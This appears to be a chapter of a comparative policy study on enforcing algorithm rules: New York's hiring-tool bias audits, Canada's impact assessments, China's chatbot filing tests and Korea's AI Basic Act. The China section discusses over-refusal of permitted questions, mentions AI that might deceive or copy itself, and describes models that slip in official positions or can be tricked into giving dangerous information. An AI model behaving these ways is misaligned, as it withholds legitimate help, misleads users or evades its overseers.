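Unlike Colorado's 2024 act, which let each company choose its own measures of discrimination, New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes one for hiring software. The law, which the City Council passed in November 2021, bars employers from screening applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has compared each tool's results by sex and race within the past year. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded to it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

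### What the employer must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or make recommendations about people who apply for a job or promotion. The employer must publish on its website a summary of the latest bias audit and the date it started using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool on candidates who live in the city, the employer must tell them that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

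An employer can meet the notice requirement by posting one standing notice on its careers page, so an applicant may never see it. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but under the city's rules the employer need not provide one.

These duties fall on the employer even if it rents the software from a vendor, as most do. The vendor may commission the audit, and several employers may share one. DCWP does not approve auditors, but an auditor can't have a financial interest in the vendor or the employer, or have helped develop or distribute the tool.

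| Question | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The employer or employment agency |
| On what trigger? | Using a covered tool to screen people for a job or promotion |
| What must it do or achieve? | Obtain a yearly independent audit, publish a summary and notify candidates |
| What evidence remains? | The published summary, which must stay online for six months after the last use of the tool |
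| Who checks it, and with what access? | DCWP, mostly after a complaint; anyone can read a published summary |
| What follows from failure? | A penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one |

Each day an employer uses a tool unlawfully counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but they note that the law does not specify whether each system, job posting or applicant also counts as a separate violation.

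### The impact ratio

The audit must report an *impact ratio* for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool picks 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 40 per cent | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 30 | 30 per cent | 0.75 |

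U.S. federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below 0.8, and the tool would have had to select two more women to reach that threshold.

Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.75 ratio but not to act on it. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that this law lets an employer keep using a tool even if the audit suggests that it disadvantages a group. An employer with a ratio of 0.1 could comply as fully as one with a ratio of 1. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but the Commission on Human Rights, not DCWP, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law.

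Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the pass mark. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers set quite different pass marks in practice. An invented example with 100 men and 100 women shows how much the pass mark can affect the result.

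| What the auditor counts | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants above the median score | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Applicants in the top 20, whom the employer interviews | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The employer would publish the ratio of 1.00, although its interviews went to three times as many men as women.

### Which tools the law covers

The statute applies to a tool that an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, that could include any score that recruiters take seriously. DCWP's final rule, issued in April 2023, limits the phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

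DCWP's first draft, from September 2022, covered outputs that "overrule or modify" such conclusions. A score that lowered a recruiter's opinion of an applicant without reversing it could have counted under the draft, but usually would not under the final rule. Research on the public consultation, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition. However, DCWP widened the rule in another respect by relaxing the technical description of machine learning.

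An employer might give 40 per cent of the weight to a software score, 40 per cent to an interview and 20 per cent to a written test. The law wouldn't cover the software, because the interview counts just as much. If the employer moved one percentage point from the interview to the score, it would need an audit. Many recruiters don't use fixed weights, and someone who glances at a score while reading a CV may not know how much it influenced her.

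The employer makes this judgement itself, and the law provides no formal way to challenge it. Two employers can use identical software but have different duties because they describe their hiring processes differently. An employer can avoid the duty by saying that people play a large enough part in its decisions, as with the word "solely" in the GDPR.

### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The 391 employers were mainly ones that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

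The study found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice. Even trained students found the search frustrating and often ran out of time after clicking through more than a dozen pages.

It would be easy to conclude that some 95 per cent of these employers broke the law, but Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

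- The employer uses no such tool.
- It doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it because of the legal risk.
- It sends its notices by email or post.
- It has put the documents where applicants can't easily find them.

Only some of these would be violations, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". A researcher can count the employers that visibly comply but can't calculate the share that break the law, because nobody knows how many the law covers.

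The researchers also emailed employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen to comply by not using them for New York City jobs. This is a rare documented case of the law changing a decision, though nobody knows whether applicants fared better without the software.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results also had good reason not to publish them. People in the audit industry told interviewers for a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer's lawyers might consider the city's penalty the smaller risk.

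### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent 18 months and hundreds of hours looking for every public audit. The search took so long because the city keeps no register and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. By early November 2024, they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations and produced by 11 auditors. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tools, but the rest should have had a new audit.

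In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, which helps explain why this share is so much higher than in the earlier study, where nine of 386 ratios were low. DCWP's own worked example has 23 ratios, and only the one for Native American and Alaska Native women is below 0.8. The imaginary tool selected 7 of these 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The 53 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. To limit such noise, the rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but this often leaves Indigenous applicants with no result.

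Missing data made even the larger groups' ratios uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. DCWP forbids auditors from filling these gaps by inferring a person's race or sex.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing demographic data could change the results. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. It also assesses 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 36 out of 150, or 24 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would rise to 1.43.

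Under this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios that could be tested might have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when the researchers assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. Auditors could reduce the uncertainty by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, but the rules don't require it.

About 16 per cent of the audit reports relied on test data instead of records of real applicants. An auditor may use test data when an employer has too few hiring records, and DCWP set no requirements for this data so that best practices could develop. In at least one audit, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios did not measure how the tool treats people.

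Audits that used real records could also mislead readers. An employer may rely on an audit that pools its data with other employers', and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data was its own. In 86 per cent of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it. One vendor nevertheless wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". This claim resembles the symbolic compliance that Edelman described in employment law.

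### The Comptroller's test of the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had received only two complaints about these tools during that period, according to Hoodline (2026).

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public information line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which produces many of the bias audits. DCWP also asks applicants who complain to give the name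 and type of the tool, which they would rarely know if the employer had illegally sent no notice.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies' published audits. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. No tribunal has ruled on these, so some may turn out to be lawful. But DCWP's single finding is hard to defend because the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

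Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of companies with published audits, and both reviews started from those lists. The reviews therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply, and would have missed any that used a covered tool but published nothing.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, DCWP's commissioner at the time, had already told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She promised an "education-first approach". The Comptroller found that DCWP could look for violations without waiting for complaints but rarely did.

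### The city's response and enforcement in 2026

DCWP replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources mostly confined it to answering complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that relies on complaints will see little evidence if most complaints never reach it. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. Its commitments included tracking complaints properly, monitoring whether employers renew their audits each year, and asking for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the 17 potential problems.

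Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have been publicly reported in 2026 up to early December.

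### The case for the law

In 2023, Local Law 144 gave the public its first regular source of figures on how commercial hiring software treated different groups. It also created a working audit practice. Wright and colleagues, who are mostly critical of the law, agree that it opened a market for auditors and increased public information about the tools. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their company built to run the required tests, and use the experience to advise other cities and states on writing better tests.

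The prescribed calculation also made much of the criticism possible. Gerchick and colleagues found tables in which the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Any reader can find such a mistake by redoing the division, but nobody could have checked "reasonable care" under Colorado's 2024 act that way.

This defence is convincing for the ratio but much less so for the rest of the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Even with an exact formula, they can't find out while employers decide whether to apply it and can withhold a bad result with little risk of a penalty.

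Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. A register would make missed renewals easy to see, but it would omit employers that consider themselves outside the law. The city could require those employers to file a short statement of how they use the software and how much weight they give its score. A simpler rule would ignore that weight and cover all software that scores or ranks applicants. Employers would have to pay for more audits, but an inspector would only need to establish that they use the software.

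## Canada's impact assessments for government systems

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration, launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The directive covers any government system that makes an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit, or that helps an official make one, however much weight the official gives its output. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having someone click "confirm" at the end, as a bank might try to do under the GDPR.

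Each department completes a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system in one of four levels. Higher levels carry more duties, so a system whose mistakes are brief and easy to reverse needs less scrutiny than one that can do permanent harm.

### From answers to a level

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Nearly two-thirds of the risk points come from questions about the decision's impact and the data the system uses.

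The department adds up its risk points to get a raw impact score. If its mitigation answers earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, the score falls by 15 per cent. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the level. The 2023 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attached these duties to each one:

| Duty | Level I (up to 25 per cent) | Level II (26 to 50) | Level III (51 to 75) | Level IV (76 or more) |
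|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | A plain-language notice | A notice and a published description of the system | The same as Level III |
| Final decision by a human | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
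| Approval before use | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board |

At the lowest level of the scale, a department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must explain each refusal to the person concerned. At every level, it must test the system for unintended bias before launch and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

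### An AI assistant for pay cases

Public Services and Procurement Canada, a federal department, planned an AI assistant to help clear a backlog of pay cases. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* shows how answers earn points. For example, the answer that the project was still in its design phase added none. The department's published scores fit the maximums in an earlier edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which were 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation.

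| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | Total of the risk answers | 54 out of 126 |
| Mitigation score | 37 ÷ 46 | 80.4 per cent, enough for the deduction |
| Current score | 54 × 0.85 | 45.9, which the form rounds to 46 |
| Share of the maximum | 46 ÷ 126 | 36.5 per cent |
| Level | Between 26 and 50 per cent | Level II |

The department therefore had to consult at least one outside expert and publish the review or a summary. It also had to post a notice, document the system for staff, and analyse how it might affect women, men and other groups differently. The directive did not require a human to make the final decision or a senior official to approve the system.

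The assistant's mitigation score of 37 was the lowest whole number that earned the deduction. Without the deduction, the assistant would have scored 43 per cent, still in Level II, so the deduction did not change its level. The deduction can matter a great deal near a boundary between levels. On the current scale, a system with a raw score of 95 and 61 mitigation points stays at 56 per cent, in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. One more mitigation point lowers it to 48 per cent, in Level II, where a human is not required to make the final decision.

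Some systems score close to the boundary between two levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give 30 points, or 24 per cent on the older scale, to an employment insurance system that looks for cases where recalculating a claim would change nothing. The system was three points short of Level II, and as a Level I system it needed neither peer review nor a notice.

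A more serious weakness is that, under the current instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option. For questions about risk, this means a department can end up with lighter duties because it knows less about its own system.

### The 2025 revision

The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025, after its fourth review. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, better testing and monitoring, and stronger accountability for senior officials among the amendment's aims. The questionnaire grew from 85 questions to 106 and gained more space to explain a system's effects.

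*Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from Button, a company that helps government teams complete the assessments, reports that a department's deputy minister, its top official, must now personally authorise systems at Level II as well as Level III. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply. The pay assistant would now need the deputy minister's personal approval, which gives at least one senior official a reason to read the assessment, although that official also runs the department that wants the system.

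### Few assessments, and an unknown number missing

In April 2024, the public register of assessments had 18 entries, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. Researchers at Western University had compiled a database of 303 automated tools in government and found published assessments for only 4 per cent of them. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and reports that the government's AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems at 42 institutions but few completed assessments.

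The number of systems that needed an assessment is unknown, as it was for New York's employers, so these figures don't show that departments broke the rules for hundreds of systems. Many of the 409 systems search documents, translate text or help staff write code, and 44 per cent were still in development. Only 21 per cent, or about 88 systems, were recorded as using personal information, though another 24 per cent of entries did not specify their data.

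Part of the difficulty is that the directive covers a wide range of systems but leaves out important institutions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to about 97 institutions. It excludes the tax agency and the armed forces. It also excludes national security systems, although the guide encourages departments to follow as many of the requirements as they can for those systems. Under the guide, the directive covers a system that sorts applications by criteria a machine has worked out, but not one that sorts them by age or province under a clear legal rule. Each department decides whether its system is covered, with advice from its lawyers and the Secretariat.

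Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used since 2018 to condense visa files into short summaries, shows how hard it can be to tell whether the directive covers a tool. The immigration department says that Chinook is an Excel-based tool, not AI, and that it makes no decisions. Neither point would exempt it, because the directive covers tools other than AI and the guide's examples include summaries that help officers decide whether someone is eligible. Chinook's age might exempt it, because the directive applies to systems from before April 2020 only if a department has significantly modified them. Das and colleagues did not find Chinook by name in the AI register.

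The register is an early version that officials assembled from existing sources, including published assessments, parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. More than five years after the duty began, the government still had no complete list it could use to find missing assessments.

### What the visa assessment left out

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of a Level II system that sorts visitor-visa applications from abroad by complexity and can automatically find some applicants eligible. Officers make every refusal, and they don't see the system's analysis. Withholding the analysis is a sensible way to limit automation bias, since officers can't defer to something they haven't seen.

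The National Research Council, a federal research body, conducted the required peer review. It praised the transparency of the system's decision tree, a model that reaches a result through a series of branching tests. It also recommended experimenting with more complex models, such as neural networks, but the immigration department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The review focused mostly on the modelling and less on how officers work. The Secretariat did not publish its guide to conducting these reviews until January 2025.

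The assessment gives the public much less detail than its length suggests. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. The department reported having processes for testing for bias and logging overrides, but many of the records are not public. The assessment also includes little about which facts the model uses, how it defines complexity or how the sorting affects what happens to an application.

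The immigration department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it automates only favourable findings. Das and colleagues compared this rating with applicants' Reddit posts. Some described waits of many months, and one woman feared that her parents would not get visas in time for the birth of her child. Reddit users don't represent all applicants, and the posts can't show that the sorting system caused a delay or refusal. But a system that never refuses anyone can still affect who waits longer, and the department's reason for its low rating doesn't address that.

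Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, states that nobody had found the department in breach of the directive. It adds that the department received a perfect score for compliance in the government's internal management review and had published more assessments than any other department. It may well be the most diligent department, but its visa assessment shows that a department can receive a perfect score while disclosing very little.

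### American agencies and their vendors

The United States has had trouble getting federal agencies to follow simpler rules about their own AI. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) of Stanford University checked public evidence for 45 requirements in two executive orders and a statute. They could verify compliance with fewer than 40 per cent of them. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published the required list of their AI uses, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Whether an agency has published a list is easy to check, so vague wording can't explain most of that failure. Some agencies may have complied without publishing proof, but outsiders had no way to tell.

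An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office uses two tiers instead of Canada's four. It calls AI "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, and arrange human oversight and appeals. They are supposed to stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing and report the waiver to the budget office. As in Canada, the agency classifies its own systems, and the "principal basis" test gives it more room to argue that a system isn't covered than Canada's test, which includes any system that contributes to a decision.

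Agencies often buy their systems and must rely on the seller for information about them. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a form that American state and local governments use to question AI vendors. The form has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data and performance. The researchers analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

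Officials wanted the forms to help them assess risk, but vendors often treated them as marketing or as an easy formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that officials needed to decide. Vendors worried about legal risk and about revealing too much to competitors, and they had little to gain from being frank. The coalition of governments behind the form mainly checked that vendors had answered every question, not whether the answers were accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation, if independent tests or outside evaluation follow.

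Canadian departments have stronger rights on paper. The directive requires them to keep the right to access and test a vendor's software, and to let outsiders audit it when an investigation or court case requires it. External vendors supplied about 38 per cent of the systems in Canada's AI register, so this right could matter often. But departments have less incentive to use it because they are instructed to give unknown answers the lowest score. If a vendor won't explain how a model works, the department can leave the question unresolved and receive a lower risk score.

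### Whether tiers solve the problem

| Question | Canada's directive |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | The senior official responsible for the programme |
| On what trigger? | Putting into use a system that makes or supports an administrative decision |
| What must that person do or achieve? | Publish an assessment and carry out the duties for its level |
| What evidence remains? | The assessment and, from Level II, the peer review or a summary |
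| Who checks it, and with what access? | The Treasury Board Secretariat, which also helps departments complete the form |
| What follows from failure? | Whatever measure the Treasury Board considers appropriate under the law on government finances, but no fine from an outside regulator |

The third answer is much better than "effective oversight" because a department can find out early in a project whether it needs one expert or two, and a reader can check the arithmetic in a published assessment, as with the pay assistant. Tiers also save effort, since a department doesn't have to treat a tool that sorts simple claims as strictly as one that could make someone lose their home.

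However, the tiers move much of the vagueness into the questionnaire. They specify how much review a high-impact system needs, but the department must still judge whether its system's impact is high. It has a reason to rate the impact low, because a lower level means less work and fewer people who can object. Some of the duties are also vague, such as the requirement that explanations be "meaningful". At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, but this does not ensure that the person can catch errors, as Green found with similar policies elsewhere.

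Tiers therefore help departments that are unsure what to do, but they do little about a department that scores itself too generously or never fills in the form. Colorado's repealed act also relied on self-assessment, but it would have let the attorney general demand the documents and sue. Canada could have an independent body rescore a random sample of assessments each year, with access to the systems and the records behind the answers. It could also give unknown answers the highest risk score instead of the lowest, so that departments would have a strong reason to get the facts from vendors before buying a system.

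## China's numerical tests and South Korea's general duties

Chinese companies test their own chatbots, much as Canadian departments score their own systems, but Chinese officials then test the chatbots too and can hold back their launch.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contain duties as broad as any in Europe and set no numerical standards for meeting them. Companies must take "effective measures" to make their services more transparent and the output more accurate and reliable. They must also uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that endangers national security.

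### The filing procedure

Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice covers most public chatbots. The filing looks like a formality on paper because it uses the procedure in 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after launch.

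Scholars have disagreed about whether it works that way. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them, as a licensing authority would. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise asked Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. Their accounts support Sheehan. The old registration is still easy, but regulators have added a much harder filing for generative AI, in which officials test the model before launch.

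A guide for companies in Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps for filing a large AI model. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and runs its own assessment. It then submits the results, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and two kinds of test account, one with the company's extra content filters and one without. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the national office reviews it again and issues a filing number. A company that fails at the provincial stage changes its documents or its model and resubmits, while one that fails at the national stage must start a new filing.

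The account without filters lets officials see what the model itself produces, which can differ a good deal from what the public sees. Woo (2025) reports in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers.

### The numbers

A company preparing to file can find out what to test in TC260-003, a technical document named after the committee that wrote it. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks in five groups:

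| Group | Risks | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values, such as inciting separatism, but also promoting violence or pornography | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination, such as by sex, age or health | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information | 2 | 20 |

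The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of the risks. The company runs this test three times, judging the answers once by hand, once with keywords and once with a classification model (software trained to sort text into categories).

A model could pass this test by refusing to answer anything. The document therefore adds two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, which cover the first two groups of risks. The second contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups. In samples of at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first and no more than 5 per cent of the second.

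A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of the source's content is "illegal and unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the whole collection of training data, at least 96 per cent must be free of the listed risks.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has covered the same subject since 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the figures for question banks and pass rates. The 90 per cent threshold is in its main text, while the bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for Reference". TC260-003 told companies to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each company choose the number.

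Like Europe's harmonised standards, these documents are formally separate from the law. TC260-003 even lets a company report that it has met the requirements only partially, if it explains the shortfall and how it plans to meet the rest. The thresholds matter because the CAC can withhold a filing number from a company that misses them.

### One test worked through

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with the smallest samples allowed.

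| Test | Questions drawn | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 900 acceptable | 925, pass |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 285 refusals | 288, pass |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 15 refusals | 18, fail |

The chatbot is too cautious, so the company retrains it to refuse less. It now refuses only 10 of the questions it should answer, which passes that test, but it also refuses only 281 of the questions it should refuse, which fails the other. The company has to find a version that passes both tests. An official with the questions and answers could repeat the count, although people may still disagree about whether a particular answer harms "the image of the state".

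A model can reach the passing score of 925 despite a serious fault. If the bank holds 50 questions on age discrimination, a random half of it will include about 25 of them. The model could give a discriminatory answer to all 25, fail another 50 questions on other subjects, and still score 92.5 per cent. Neither document sets a separate pass rate for each risk.

### Filings and repeated attempts

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had completed a lighter registration, which requires no safety assessment report under the Guangzhou guide.

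| Date | Services filed |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 |
| March 2025 | 346 |
| November 2025 | 611 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

The first three figures come from Bit Wise, Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again, though some may keep doing this for a long time.

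An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model failed the first round and nobody explained why, according to Marketing-Interactive's summary of the newspaper's report. The model passed after months of "guessing and adjusting". The test companies run themselves has published thresholds, but the one officials run apparently doesn't, and a company that fails it may not learn which requirement it missed.

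Even so, the filing influences companies more than most of the European and North American duties described so far do. A company has to satisfy the regulator before it earns anything from the public, whereas a New York employer can use unaudited software for years before anyone asks about it. The CAC also requires applications to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so anyone can see when the number is missing. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down services that haven't filed, particularly those with many users or illegal content.

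### What the tests measure

Only 8 of the 31 risks concern core socialist values, and a few of those, such as the promotion of terrorism or pornography, would worry regulators almost anywhere. The written minimum number of questions is slightly higher for discrimination (450) than for core socialist values (400).

In practice, political content appears to matter most. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security would be central to the official tests. The Financial Times report described local officials asking mostly about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. The test makes a vague duty exact, but much of that duty is to censor. A chatbot that gave a truthful account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre would be more accurate but less likely to get a filing number.

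The rules may also have benefits. Woo reports that outside researchers found Chinese chatbots safer by some measures, with less violent and pornographic content and less risk of steering people towards self-harm. But Sheehan told Woo that, in English, Chinese chatbots can be easier to trick into giving dangerous information than American ones.

The tests largely leave out the severe risks that worry researchers elsewhere. TC260-003 told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but set no question bank or pass rate for these risks. The 2025 standard dropped the chapter that contained the warning.

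### Tuning to a fixed test

A company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without changing how it answers others. The risk is high here because the company writes its own question bank. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but does not require the company to exclude the training questions from the final test.

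Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of a bank of 2,000 test questions acceptably. The company then trains it on those questions, and its score rises to 97 per cent. On 2,000 new questions about the same risks, it scores 84 per cent. The company can truthfully report 97 per cent, but 84 per cent is a better guide to how the model will answer the public.

A company can also choose easier questions. The minimum numbers of questions for the 31 risks add up to 1,130, which leaves 870 of the 2,000 to the company's discretion. If those 870 are easy and the model answers them all acceptably, it needs to answer only 930 of the other 1,130 acceptably, or 82 per cent, to score 90 per cent overall. Officials receive the questions and could notice this if they read them.

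Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies to bypass the 2,000-question Chinese* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on agencies that sell help preparing chatbots for the test. This preparation can be legitimate, since a model that learns to avoid racist answers in general has improved. Only questions the company has not seen can show whether a model has done so or has just memorised answers. Officials can check this in their own tests if they change the questions often enough.

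CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, found behaviour that the test would probably miss. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan separately. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to official Chinese positions in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. On the ten worst topics, the average share of such answers across all four models was 24 per cent in English and 59 per cent in Mandarin.

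An answer that changes the subject is not a refusal, so a model could change the subject often and stay under the 5 per cent limit. CEIAS thinks the rules are the likely cause of this behaviour, but its experiment can't establish that. Two other models, from Alibaba and Zhipu, changed the subject much less often in English, although their developers face the same rules. CEIAS also reached the models through an intermediary that may have used modified versions, and it had another AI model score the answers.

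### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its duties on important decisions resemble Europe's more than China's and apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending.

A business that provides such a system must plan how to manage its risks and protect its users, and have people manage and supervise the system. It must also be able to explain the system's final result and the main criteria behind it, and to outline the training data, but only as far as technically feasible. That condition could excuse a lender whose model is too complex to explain, although the same lender would be in breach of the American credit rules.

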